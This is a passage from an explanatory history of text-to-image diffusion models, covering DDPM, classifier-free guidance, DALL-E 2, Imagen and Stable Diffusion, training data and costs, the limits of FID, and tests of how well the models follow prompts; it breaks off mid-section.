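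Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues tried this on points arranged in a spiral, handwritten digits and small photographs, among other things. Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, could still write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had shown that diffusion models could make high-quality pictures. They then did so. Their version adds noise using this formula:

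x_t = √a_t × x_0 + √(1 − a_t) × e

Here x_0 is the original picture, written as a long list of numbers between −1 (darkest) and 1 (brightest), and e is the noise, an equally long list of random numbers. The noisy picture at step t is x_t, and a_t shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps. With the settings Ho and his colleagues chose, the formula multiplies the picture by about 0.28 and the noise by about 0.96 at the halfway point. By the last step it multiplies the picture by about 0.006, and nothing recognisable remains. The formula gives the noisy picture at any step directly, so nobody has to add noise hundreds of times to make one training example.

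Training repeats four operations:

1. Take a real picture and pick a step t at random.
2. Draw some noise, e, and mix it in using the formula.
3. Give the network the noisy picture and the step number, and have it predict e.
4. Calculate the loss, |e − e_predicted|², which adds up the squared errors, and adjust the network slightly to reduce it.

Under the theory, errors at different noise levels get different weights. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights, which shifted the network's training toward very noisy pictures, where the task is harder. On a standard collection of tiny photographs, this lowered their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 13.51 to 3.17. FID measures how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

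To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards, using this formula at each step:

x_(t−1) = [x_t − b_t × e_predicted / √(1 − a_t)] / √(1 − b_t) + σ_t × z

The number b_t is the amount of noise the original process added at step t, and it never exceeds 0.02. The network predicts all the noise in the picture, but the program removes only a small fraction of it. It then adds a little new noise, z, scaled by σ_t, and runs the network again on the result.

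Removing all the noise in one step would be faster but would produce a blur, because a network trained on squared errors outputs the average of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise. With small steps, chance gradually narrows the possibilities. A patch on the left may come out slightly darker, the network uses that patch in its next prediction, and over a few hundred steps the patch becomes a cat's ear.

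This training is simpler than a GAN's because the target is always the noise that the trainers added, whereas a GAN's generator is trained against a second network, the discriminator, that keeps changing. But in 2020, diffusion offered few advantages to someone who wanted a picture. Ho's images of bedrooms and churches were only about as good as those from ProgressiveGAN, a GAN from 2017. Each picture took 1,000 passes through the network, and there was no way to enter a prompt.

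OpenAI's Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal addressed speed first. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (February 2021), they got good pictures from as few as 50 passes. They also saw signs that quality would improve predictably with more computing power for training.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, May 2021) suggested two possible reasons why GANs were still ahead of diffusion models on varied collections such as ImageNet. Researchers had spent years refining the networks inside GANs, and a GAN's user could give up some variety in exchange for better individual pictures.

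Dhariwal and Nichol therefore refined the U-Net, the network inside the diffusion model. A U-Net shrinks a picture in stages, which helps it take in the overall layout, then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry the detail across. They gave it more attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. They addressed the second problem with guidance.

### Guidance

The first kind of guidance needed a second network, a classifier that could recognise objects in noisy pictures. At each step, the program adjusted the picture slightly to raise the probability the classifier gave to a label such as "malamute". DeepDream's makers had got bananas out of noise in a similar way, but here the diffusion model also kept the picture realistic.

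A classifier recognizes only a fixed list of categories, so it is little help with a prompt such as "a corgi on a beach". *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises another concern, that changing a picture to suit a classifier can fool it. Researchers also used a classifier to calculate the quality scores, so better scores didn't necessarily mean better pictures.

Their solution, which they first presented at a workshop in December 2021, uses only the diffusion model. During training, the program hides the label from the network for a random 10% or 20% of the examples. The same network therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without a label. Nichol and colleagues used this method in GLIDE with captions instead of labels, replacing 20% of them with empty text. To make a picture, the program runs the network twice at every step and combines the two predictions:

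ê = e(no prompt) + s × [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Setting s above 1 exaggerates the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise. If the network predicts noise of 0.20 for one number in the picture without the prompt and 0.30 with it, setting s to 1 gives 0.30, the ordinary prediction. Setting it to 3 gives 0.20 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.50, and setting it to 7.5, a common choice in Stable Diffusion, gives 0.95.

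We can see why this helps by putting it in terms of probability. If the predictions were perfect, guidance would favour each picture x, given a prompt y, roughly in proportion to:

p(x) × p(y|x)^s

The first part is how common such a picture is, and the second is the probability that someone would give it that caption, raised to the power s.

Suppose that only two kinds of picture suit the prompt "a dog", and that both are equally common. One shows a dog in full view, and the other shows a dog half hidden in shadow. People would caption the first "a dog" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. With s at 1, the shadowy dog turns up 36% of the time. This falls to 15% with s at 3 and to about 1% at 7.5. Nearly every picture then shows a dog in full view, which makes the dogs easier to recognize but the pictures less varied. Real predictions aren't perfect, so this is only an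 approximation, but the effect shows up in practice.

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance on ImageNet using FID, where lower is better. FID was 7.27 without guidance and improved to 2.43 with a little guidance (strength s = 1.3). At s = 5 it worsened to 21.53, because strong guidance makes the pictures less varied and FID penalises a lack of variety. Between no guidance and s = 5, a score that rewards pictures for clearly showing one thing rose from 82 to 421. People who want one good picture of a dog will usually prefer the stronger guidance, despite its worse FID.

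Strong guidance also tended to produce garish colours. To see why, suppose the number in our example is 0.10 in the noisy picture, at a step where a_t is 0.25. Rearranging the noise formula gives the clean value that each prediction implies:

| s | Predicted noise | Implied clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| 7.5 | 0.95 | −1.45 |

The scale stops at −1, so no real picture has a value of −1.45. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Imagen, traced the unnatural pictures to values like this. The network never saw such values in training, and the error feeds into every later step.

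Cutting the number off at −1 prevents the worst failures, but it leaves large areas stuck at the darkest or brightest setting. Saharia and his colleagues instead picked a limit at each step based on how far the values had strayed, cut off anything beyond it, and divided every value in the picture by that limit. With a limit of 1.5, for example, −1.45 becomes −0.97 and a neighbouring value of −0.67 becomes −0.45, which preserves the contrast between them. This method, which they called dynamic thresholding, let them use much stronger guidance than earlier systems could.

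Guidance makes each step take about twice as long, because the network runs twice instead of once. The makers of image generators evidently thought it was worth the extra time. *Generative Models* (2026), a technical survey, lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the classifier-free method. Nichol and his colleagues had also tried guiding GLIDE with CLIP, much as hobbyists had done with VQGAN, but human judges preferred the classifier-free pictures for both realism and fit to the caption.

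### DALL-E 2

CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, which records much of the picture's content and style. OpenAI built DALL-E 2 to do the reverse and turn an embedding into a picture. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) named the method unCLIP.

It has two main parts. The first, called the prior, reads the prompt y and generates an embedding z for a picture that would suit it. The second, called the decoder, turns the embedding into the picture x. In symbols:

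p(x|y) = p(x|z, y) × p(z|y)

The probability of getting a particular picture from a prompt is the probability that the prior generates that picture's embedding, times the probability that the decoder then produces the picture. A single multiplication is enough because each picture has only one embedding.

The prior has to fill in details that the caption leaves out. "A dog on a beach", for example, doesn't specify the breed, the weather or whether the image is a photograph or a watercolour. The prior is also a diffusion model, but it removes noise from a list of numbers rather than from a picture. It generates two embeddings, and the program keeps the one that matches the caption better.

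CLIP can also make an embedding from the caption itself, so Ramesh and his colleagues used small models to test whether the prior helped. It did, but fairly modestly. Giving the caption's embedding to a decoder trained on picture embeddings gave an FID of 16.55. Training a decoder on caption embeddings from the start improved this to 9.16, and using a prior improved it to 7.99. Human judges preferred the version with a prior to the decoder trained on captions 57% of the time for realism, but only 53% of the time for fit to the caption, which is barely distinguishable from a tie.

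The decoder is the earlier GLIDE network of 3.5 billion parameters, modified to take in the embedding. It makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two smaller diffusion models enlarge to 256 by 256 and then to 1,024 by 1,024. The small picture takes 250 steps to make, and the enlargements take 27 and 15.

The new arrangement mainly improved variety. When users turn up the guidance in GLIDE, the camera angles, colours and sizes in its pictures become more alike. In DALL-E 2, the prior sets the scene's contents before the decoder starts, so stronger guidance improves the lighting and shadows without making every scene alike. Human judges found DALL-E 2's sets of pictures more varied than GLIDE's about 70% of the time, but slightly preferred GLIDE for realism and fit to the caption. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the embedding often failed to preserve which colour belonged to which object.

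The embedding also made new kinds of editing possible. A user could supply an existing picture instead of a prompt, and the decoder would produce variations with the same subject and style but different details. The program could also blend two pictures by moving gradually from one picture's embedding to the other's.

### Imagen

Google's Imagen reads the prompt with T5-XXL, a language model with 4.6 billion parameters trained only on text. It does not use CLIP for this, and it has no prior. The Imagen team froze T5-XXL, leaving its parameters unchanged while they trained the rest of the system, so they could process all the captions once, in advance, and save the results.

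T5 can guide an image generator well even though it was trained without pictures. There is far more text than captioned pictures, and T5's training text included much longer and more complicated sentences than people usually write under a photograph. Saharia and colleagues compared it with CLIP's text network. The two did about equally well on COCO's mostly simple captions, but on a set of 200 harder prompts, human judges preferred the pictures made with T5 in all 11 categories.

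The most surprising result in the paper was that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image model did. A laboratory could therefore improve its pictures by using advances from language modeling, a separate field in which companies were already spending heavily.

Imagen uses cross-attention to make the picture follow the prompt. T5 turns the prompt into a sequence of lists of numbers, one for each word or part of a word. For each area of the unfinished picture, Imagen then calculates how relevant each list is and takes more information from the most relevant ones. An area becoming a hat can draw mostly on "red" and "hat", while the area below it draws on "panda". This worked considerably better than averaging the lists into one.

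The rest resembles DALL-E 2's decoder. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters makes a 64-by-64-pixel picture, and two others, with 600 million and 400 million parameters, enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. Enlarging the picture could also enlarge its flaws, so the team added noise to the small pictures when training the two enlarging models and gave those models the noise level as an input. The models learned to repair a picture as well as enlarge it.

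### Stable Diffusion

DALL-E 2 and Imagen reduce computation by starting with a tiny picture. Stable Diffusion does so by working on a compressed picture, a method called latent diffusion. An encoder network converts a picture into a smaller block of numbers, and a decoder network turns the block back into a picture.

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers, because each pixel needs separate values for red, green and blue. In Stable Diffusion the compressed version is 64 by 64 with four values at each point, or 16,384 numbers, so each step works with 48 times fewer numbers. The decoder runs only once, at the end.

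The compression loses little of value, because most of the information in a digital picture describes details that people can't see. Rombach and colleagues tested shrinking the width and height by factors of 1 (no compression), 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, using the same amount of computing each time. With little or no compression, training was slow because much of the computing went into invisible detail. At 32, the compression removed important information, and the pictures soon stopped improving. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well. After two million training steps on ImageNet, the version with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points better than the uncompressed one. Stable Diffusion also uses a factor of 8.

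The first DALL-E lost fine detail because it compressed images more heavily. It predicted its codes one after another, and the computation this requires grows quickly with the number of codes, so OpenAI had to keep the number low. A diffusion model works on the whole compressed image at once and can handle a larger one.

The compression network also still uses a method from GANs. Like VQGAN, on which it is based, it is trained partly against a discriminator, which checks whether small patches of the rebuilt picture look real. This method produces much of the crispness in a Stable Diffusion picture, while the diffusion model determines what the picture shows.

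Rombach and his colleagues trained their own text network to read prompts and connected it to the picture by cross-attention. A later version of their paper replaced its preliminary text-to-image model with one that had 1.45 billion parameters. Guidance with s at only 1.5 nearly halved the new model's FID on COCO, from 23.31 to 12.63. This was close to the 12.24 of GLIDE, which had about four times as many parameters. For Stable Diffusion, the developers replaced the text network with the text half of CLIP and froze it, following Imagen's example.

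*Image Generation Models* describes a general move by developers from diffusion on pixels to diffusion in latent space, which required less computation. Midjourney published no design for its system, so it is unknown whether the company had already made this move in 2022.

| | DALL-E 2 | Imagen | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reads the prompt | CLIP's text network and a second one from GLIDE | T5-XXL, a frozen language model | CLIP's text network, frozen |
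| What diffusion works on | An embedding, then pixels | Pixels | A compressed picture |
| Size at the main stage | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels | 64 × 64 points, four values each |
| How it reaches full size | Two more diffusion models | Two more diffusion models | One pass through a decoder |
| Usual final size | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 512 × 512 |

### Training data and cost

All of these systems needed hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI used 650 million to train DALL-E 2's version of CLIP, and that figure is usually given for DALL-E 2 as a whole. It trained the prior, decoder and enlargers on only about 250 million, the same collection it had used for the first DALL-E. Adding the larger and messier CLIP collection to the training data for these parts made the pictures worse in early tests.

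This applies to the version of DALL-E 2 in the research paper. OpenAI trained the public version for longer, on a larger set of images that it had filtered for visual appeal and safety. Like GLIDE before it, the research version produced nearly photographic images, even though its image-generating parts were trained on no more pictures than the first DALL-E.

Outsiders couldn't use OpenAI's collection, so LAION, a non-profit started by volunteers online, set out to provide an alternative. It searched a public archive of the web for pictures with captions in the page's code, and used CLIP to discard pairs where the caption didn't fit. It published lists of web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves. The first list, LAION-400M, came out in August 2021 with about 400 million entries. LAION-5B followed in March 2022 with more than 5 billion. Akkus, Djakovic and Marquardt (2023),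 in *Multimodal Deep Learning*, a textbook written by students in Munich, called it the largest openly accessible collection of its kind.

Stable Diffusion learned from parts of LAION-5B, starting with more than 2 billion pictures with English captions and finishing with a selection that a program had predicted people would find attractive. That program based its predictions on CLIP embeddings. CLIP was also used to help choose the training pictures and to encode users' prompts. OpenAI had released CLIP for free, and so supplied several parts of a competitor to its own DALL-E 2.

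Google trained Imagen on about 460 million internal image-text pairs and about 400 million from LAION-400M. The photographers and illustrators whose work appeared in these collections had not agreed to its use, and many objected once they found out.

Google didn't publish what Imagen cost to train, and OpenAI didn't publish a figure for DALL-E 2. Google did report that it trained Imagen's main model on 256 of its own TPU v4 chips and each enlarger on 128. The main model processed 2,048 pictures at a time for 2.5 million steps, or about 5.1 billion examples, which is roughly six passes through the whole collection.

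Stable Diffusion's developers reported using 150,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 processors to train it, which Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, valued at about $600,000 at market prices. Spread over 256 processors, this would take a little over three weeks. The figure covers only the final training, not salaries, failed experiments or earlier research, so the real cost was higher. But a start-up could still afford it, and once the model was public, others could use it without paying to train it again.

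### When each part became available

Researchers had published almost every part of the 2022 systems by the end of 2021. The main additions in 2022 were DALL-E 2's prior, Imagen's use of a very large frozen language model, dynamic thresholding and the larger LAION collection. Even these had precedents. For example, a 2021 GAN had used a smaller language model to encode captions, and Katherine Crowson had trained diffusion models on CLIP's text embeddings.

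| Part | Date it became public | Where it ended up |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models | March 2015 | All three |
| U-Net | May 2015 | All three |
| T5 language model | October 2019 | Imagen |
| High-quality pictures from diffusion | June 2020 | All three |
| VQGAN, the basis of the compression network | December 2020 | Stable Diffusion |
| CLIP | January 2021 | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion |
| Good pictures in about 50 steps | February 2021 | All three, in various forms |
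| Guidance with a classifier | May 2021 | Replaced by the classifier-free method |
| LAION-400M | August 2021 | Imagen |
| Classifier-free guidance | December 2021 | All three |
| GLIDE's text-to-image network | December 2021 | DALL-E 2 |
| Latent diffusion | December 2021 | Stable Diffusion |
| LAION-5B | March 2022 | Stable Diffusion |
| Prior that generates CLIP embeddings from captions | April 2022 | DALL-E 2 |
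| Large frozen language model as prompt reader, with dynamic thresholding | May 2022 | Imagen |

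## How large the improvement was, and whether it was a jump

The change in picture quality in 2022 looked discontinuous to some people, including the Google researcher Alex Irpan. Whether it was discontinuous depends on what we compare it with.

A jump is progress well above the earlier trend on a stated measure. If the record for a race falls by one second a year for a decade and then by ten seconds in an afternoon, that afternoon's drop is a jump, equal to ten years of ordinary progress. If the record had already been falling by ten seconds every year, the same drop would match the trend. And if the runners had trained in private and then let a crowd in, the spectators might be just as amazed, although nobody had run any faster that day than before.

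### How FID works and where it misleads

The score that researchers reported most often was FID on COCO's everyday photographs. A laboratory typically takes 30,000 COCO captions, has its model draw each one, and compares the results with COCO's real photographs. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) sets out the calculation. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every picture, real or generated, into 2,048 numbers. FID compares the averages and the spread of those numbers in the two sets:

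FID = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½)

m_r and m_g are the lists of averages for the real and the generated pictures. C_r and C_g are tables of how much each number varies and which numbers vary together, and Tr adds up a table's diagonal. If Inception produced only one number per picture, the formula would be the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in spreads (standard deviations).

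Suppose FID compared images on just one number, which averages 5 in real photographs with a spread of 3. Generator A makes flawless but rather similar pictures, which also average 5 but have a spread of only 1. Its FID is 0² + 2² = 4. Generator B makes slightly smeared pictures with an average of 4.5 and the full spread of 3, so its FID is 0.5² + 0² = 0.25. A lower FID is better, so B scores much better than A, though most people would prefer A's pictures.

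This happens in practice too. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated pictures with Stable Diffusion in 15 to 50 steps and compared them with six collections of real pictures. More steps generally improved the individual pictures, according to a program that predicts human preferences. FID improved on two collections of faces but got worse on COCO, where it correlated more closely with the variety of the pictures than with their realism.

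Human judges have often disagreed with FID. *CogView2* (2022), the paper on a Chinese model released that April, reports that extra training on COCO improved the model's FID from 24.0 to 17.5, but people thought its pictures had got worse. The paper suggests that the model may have picked up COCO's busy scenes, while the judges preferred a single clear subject. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), FID ranked CogView2 first, while people ranked Stable Diffusion first for realism and CogView2 third. *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a later version of Stable Diffusion, reports that people clearly preferred the new model to two older ones, although its FID was the worst of the three.

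FID on COCO also doesn't measure much of what people noticed in 2022. Laboratories calculate it on images of 256 by 256 pixels, so it doesn't reflect that DALL-E 2's images had 16 times as many pixels. To get the best score, they also use weaker guidance than people prefer. Nichol and colleagues, for example, set guidance at 1.5 for GLIDE's FID but 3.0 for human judges. COCO's captions are only about ten words long and don't test whether a model can draw unusual scenes, such as a panda as a mad scientist.

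In March 2021, before the leap, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* had already listed drawbacks of FID and suggested that human judging, though slower and more expensive, might become more important as models improved. FID is still useful for seeing roughly when models began to match the look and variety of ordinary photographs, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence of which pictures people would choose.

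### The scores from 2021 to 2022

The fairest comparison is between zero-shot scores, which are scores on COCO for models that had not trained on its captions. The scores for DALL-E, LAFITE, GLIDE and DALL-E 2 come from the DALL-E 2 paper by Ramesh and colleagues, and Imagen's comes from the paper by Saharia and colleagues. The two CogView models' scores come from their own papers, and the score for Parti, a second Google model, comes from the 2023 survey *RenAIssance*.

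| Model | Date of paper | Zero-shot FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | February 2021 | About 28 |
| CogView | May 2021 | 27.1 |
| LAFITE | November 2021 | 26.94 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 12.24 |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | 10.39 |
| CogView2 | April 2022 | 24.0 |
| Imagen | May 2022 | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | 7.23 |

The best score fell by about 20.7 points from DALL-E to Imagen. GLIDE accounted for 15.8 of those points, so roughly three quarters of the fall had happened by December 2021, more than three months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. GLIDE accounted for about nine tenths of the fall from DALL-E to DALL-E 2.

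Saharia and colleagues list the first DALL-E's FID as 17.89, which would reduce GLIDE's share of the fall in FID from DALL-E to Imagen to about half. They seem to have mistaken DALL-E's Inception Score, a different measure on which higher is better, for its FID. DALL-E's paper showed its scores only on graphs, from which *CogView* (2021) estimates an FID of 27.5 and an Inception Score of 17.9.

The fall in FID was uneven. Three models from three groups scored between 27 and 28 over nine months, then GLIDE scored less than half that. For comparison, the FID of GANs on COCO fell from 35.49 for AttnGAN in 2017 to 21.42 for DF-GAN in 2020, which is nearly 5 points, or about 15%, a year.

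| Step | Fall in FID | Years of GAN progress, counting points | Years of GAN progress, counting percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE to GLIDE (one month) | 14.70 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| GLIDE to DALL-E 2 (four months) | 1.85 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| DALL-E 2 to Imagen (under two months) | 3.12 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

GLIDE was a jump whether improvement is measured in points or in percentages. DALL-E 2, the system that surprised the public, was close to the old trend in points but improved about three times as fast as the trend in percentages. Imagen was well above the trend on both measures, though by less than GLIDE.

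This is only a rough guide, because the GANs had trained on COCO's captions, which makes a good score much easier to get. GANs had also improved sharply before 2022. In January 2021, XMC-GAN reached an FID of 9.33, less than half of DF-GAN's score and better than the score DALL-E 2 got fifteen months later. The advance in 2022 was getting a low FID on COCO from a model that had not specialised in it and could also draw a dolphin in an astronaut suit.

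### What human judges preferred

Votes by human judges avoid some of FID's problems, though each laboratory ran its own comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues showed five judges a picture from the first DALL-E and one from DF-GAN for the same COCO caption, and counted the majority vote. To compare GLIDE with DALL-E, Nichol and colleagues asked which of two pictures looked more photorealistic, or which fitted the caption better. They collected 1,000 judgements on each question and counted a tie as half a win for each model. The DALL-E 2 paper used much the same method to compare its model with GLIDE. OpenAI's web page for DALL-E 2 also gave figures comparing the new model with the original DALL-E.

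| Newer model against older | Wins for realism | Wins for fit to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E against DF-GAN | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| GLIDE against DALL-E | 87% | 69% |
| DALL-E 2 against DALL-E | 88.8% | 71.7% |
| DALL-E 2 against GLIDE | 48.9% | 45.3% |

The first row makes the step to DALL-E look larger than it was, because a majority vote exaggerates a preference. If each of five judges independently preferred DALL-E three times out of four, it would win about 90% of the majority votes. So the step from DALL-E to GLIDE may have been the larger one for realism.

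DALL-E 2 beat the original DALL-E by almost the same margins as GLIDE had four months earlier. OpenAI may not have run those two tests in exactly the same way, but a direct comparison also showed little difference between DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Evaluators preferred DALL-E 2's images for realism 48.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two were tied on realism. DALL-E 2 was slightly worse at matching the caption.

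Its clear lead was in variety, which people judged by comparing two grids of 16 pictures, one from each model. Variety helps anyone who wants several options for a magazine cover, but it doesn't make a single picture on social media look astonishing. The comparison may understate what people saw that spring, though, because OpenAI gave the public version more training.

Part of GLIDE's lead over DALL-E came from sharper images. When Nichol and colleagues blurred GLIDE's images by running them through DALL-E's compression network, GLIDE's win rate for realism fell from 87% to 66%. The rest of its lead must have come from other qualities, such as better shapes, lighting or composition.

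One of Google's two tests of Imagen compared it with real photographs from COCO, which gives a fixed standard. Raters saw a photograph and an Imagen picture for the same caption and chose the one that looked more real. A perfect generator would be chosen half the time. Imagen was chosen just over 39% of the time, rising to about 44% for captions that didn't mention people. Raters also judged whether the captions described the pictures accurately, and scored Imagen at 91.4 out of 100 and the real photographs at 91.9.

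COCO captions had become too easy to show differences between the best models, so Saharia and colleagues also compared systems on DrawBench, the set of 200 harder prompts on which T5 had beaten CLIP. Its categories include colours, counting, positions, misspelled words and conflicting requests such as "A panda making latte art." For each prompt, judges saw eight pictures from each of two models, none of them hand-picked. They chose which set was of higher quality and which better matched the prompt, or said they had no preference. Each category had 25 judges.

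Raters preferred Imagen overall to DALL-E 2, GLIDE, latent diffusion and VQGAN+CLIP. Against DALL-E 2, Imagen won on quality in all 11 categories and on fit to the prompt in 7. The test somewhat favoured Imagen, because Imagen's makers wrote it and took some prompts from a critical analysis of DALL-E 2 and from a Reddit forum about it. Its colour and position categories also covered weaknesses that OpenAI had already acknowledged. That could explain some of the wins on fit to the prompt, but it less easily explains why Imagen won on quality in every category.

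### The jump reading and the trend reading

People who see 2022 as a jump can point to a new method, a much wider range of subjects and styles, and results good enough to use. Hertzmann emphasized range in *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2*, written in May 2022. He wrote that earlier systems had made vague artistic imagery or realistic pictures of a few kinds of thing, whereas DALL-E 2 made many kinds of complex, high-quality pictures. He asked for candid Polaroids of a clown brunch, and in less than a minute he had ten very different pictures of clowns having a good time.

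Hertzmann also cautioned that hundreds of people were trying strange prompts and only the best results spread online. When a colleague wanted a portrait of herself with a robot pouring her coffee, DALL-E 2 sometimes turned her into a robot, had her do the pouring or gave her three arms. Finding prompts that worked took considerable trial and error.

The argument that the improvement followed a trend starts with the falling scores and the number of groups that published models at about the same time. Between March and June 2022, researchers published Make-A-Scene, CogView2, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti. *Image Generation Models* describes the whole period as one of steady improvement in methods, alongside growth in data and computing. If a single discovery had caused the improvement, we would expect the group that made it to have led for a while, but OpenAI's lead over Google lasted less than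 two months.

Parti is the hardest result to explain if diffusion was responsible for the improvement, because it isn't a diffusion model. According to *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), it predicts a picture piece by piece, as the first DALL-E did, and even uses a grid and a vocabulary of the same size. With 20 billion parameters, far more training pictures, a better compression network and guidance borrowed from diffusion models, this older approach got a slightly better (lower) FID than Imagen. Diffusion was therefore not the only way to reach the quality of 2022, though it probably took the least computing.

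The scores plateaued and then dropped sharply in December 2021. Neither reading quite fits this, since the trend reading implies a steady fall and the jump reading places the drop in 2022. Specialists noticed the improvement at the time. *Make-A-Scene* (2022), which appeared before DALL-E 2, described GLIDE as showing "vastly improved results over DALL-E".

A jump in range is harder to test because nobody was measuring range before DrawBench, a set of test prompts, came out in May 2022. The Parti paper followed in June with 1,600 prompts of its own, such as "a toaster shaking hands with a microwave". There are no earlier scores to show a trend. Still, the biggest step in range probably came with the first DALL-E in January 2021. The big step in realism came with GLIDE, and large pictures came with DALL-E 2 in April 2022, when the public saw all three improvements at once.

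### One prompt at four dates

The DALL-E 2 paper includes the prompt "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square". Teddy bears, skateboards and city streets all appear in COCO, so even a GAN from 2020 had a fair chance of learning what they look like. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of leading systems from each of the four dates on the same prompt, but the descriptions and votes in the papers give a good idea of what the results would be.

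Given a prompt for a bear on a board in a street, DF-GAN in 2020 would probably have produced brown fur and grey street in roughly plausible places, with no firm edge between them. Images at the time often had distorted objects and foregrounds that blended unnaturally into the background. In early 2021, DALL-E would probably have produced a recognisable bear on a recognisable board, but the image would have been small and blurred, even after CLIP had picked the best of many attempts. In late 2021, GLIDE could produce a sharp bear with a believable shadow without CLIP's selection, though the image was still small. In April 2022, DALL-E 2 would have produced a bear of about the same realism in an image four times as wide and four times as high, with more variety between attempts.

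The last step looks bigger if it ends with Imagen, which judges preferred to DALL-E 2. With other prompts it can look like a step backwards, as when DALL-E 2 did worse than GLIDE at drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube. For the teddy bear, though, most of the change from a smear to something like a photograph happened in two large steps during 2021, both of which someone at OpenAI could have watched.

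Outsiders had to judge progress by the tools they could use for free. In *Is Dall-E really improving?*, a post on a Harvard website, a student describes typing "Zebra Unicorn in Space" into Craiyon, a free imitation of the first DALL-E, and getting zebras with blurred faces and no unicorn. DALL-E 2 drew clear faces and included the unicorn. This is only one prompt, and it doesn't measure OpenAI's progress, since Craiyon was made outside OpenAI. But it is close to the comparison that many people made in 2022, between the best free tool they had tried and the best model in the world, which showed them well over a year of progress at once.

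## Image quality versus understanding the prompt

When people spoke of a leap in 2022, they usually treated two abilities as one: making a picture that looks real or skilful, and making it show what the prompt says. A picture can succeed at the first and fail at the second, as when someone asks for a horse riding an astronaut and gets a beautiful photograph of an astronaut riding a horse. The two abilities did not improve equally. Human judges preferred DALL-E 2 to the first DALL-E by a larger margin for realism than for fit to the caption.

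Compositionality means getting the meaning of a phrase from its parts and their order. "A horse riding an astronaut" and "an astronaut riding a horse" differ only in word order. A program that ignored word order and always used the most familiar arrangement would draw the astronaut on the horse for both prompts, which is correct only for the second. A gallery of excellent pictures is therefore weak evidence of compositionality. A better test uses prompts for which the familiar arrangement is wrong.

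### Two tests of DALL-E 2

In April 2022, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson tested DALL-E 2 on 14 prompts they had designed to expose its weaknesses, and looked at ten pictures for each (*A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*). Five of the prompts produced at least one picture that satisfied the whole request, but none produced ten.

The researchers called the visual quality "stunning". When a caption named only two or three objects, DALL-E 2 nearly always drew them all. It also kept to a requested viewpoint, such as a scene from above, which they had expected to be difficult. Most of its errors were in how objects related to each other. For a red basketball with flowers on it in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, one picture in ten was right. For a donkey and an octopus holding a rope while a cat jumped over it, the pictures included more or less everything named, but none got more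 than one of the relations right. When the researchers asked for an old man talking to his parents, no picture showed two people older than him.

The results also varied a lot between runs. When the researchers asked for a couple caught in the rain "with no umbrellas", an umbrella appeared in two of ten photographs and five of ten oil paintings. When they ran almost the same request again, one appeared in eight of ten pictures.

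Marcus and colleagues pointed out that what counts as success depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten pictures, but a system that people rely on without checking has to be right every time. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one in ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, while the chance that all ten are right is practically zero. Even if each picture has a 90% chance, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time.

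A larger test followed in August, with simpler prompts and outside judges. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) chose 15 basic relations. Eight were physical, such as in, on and under, and seven involved someone acting, such as pushing or helping. They made five prompts for each relation, with pairs drawn at random from 12 objects and characters, including a teacup, a knife, a robot and an iguana. They collected 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, and 169 people selected the ones that matched the prompt.

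On average, people judged that 22.2% of the pictures matched their prompts. The figure was 28.4% for prompts about someone acting and 16.9% for prompts about physical relations, though Conwell and Ullman suspected that some viewers were being generous. For example, a picture of one robot touching another can usually be interpreted as one helping the other.

Individual prompts varied widely around the average. People accepted 87% of the pictures of a child touching a bowl, but only 11% of the pictures of a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup, but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that it probably got the spoon right because it had trained on many pictures of spoons in cups, not because it understood "in" and "on" in general.

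The 22% figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users got what they asked for, since hardly anyone needs a picture of a box on a knife. But random pairs are a good test of compositionality, because a model often can't get them right by reproducing a familiar arrangement.

### Marcus's argument from the horse and the astronaut

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and promoted it as having a "deep level of language understanding". Marcus (2022) disputed this in *Horse rides astronaut*. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse very well, but four attempts at a horse riding an astronaut all failed.

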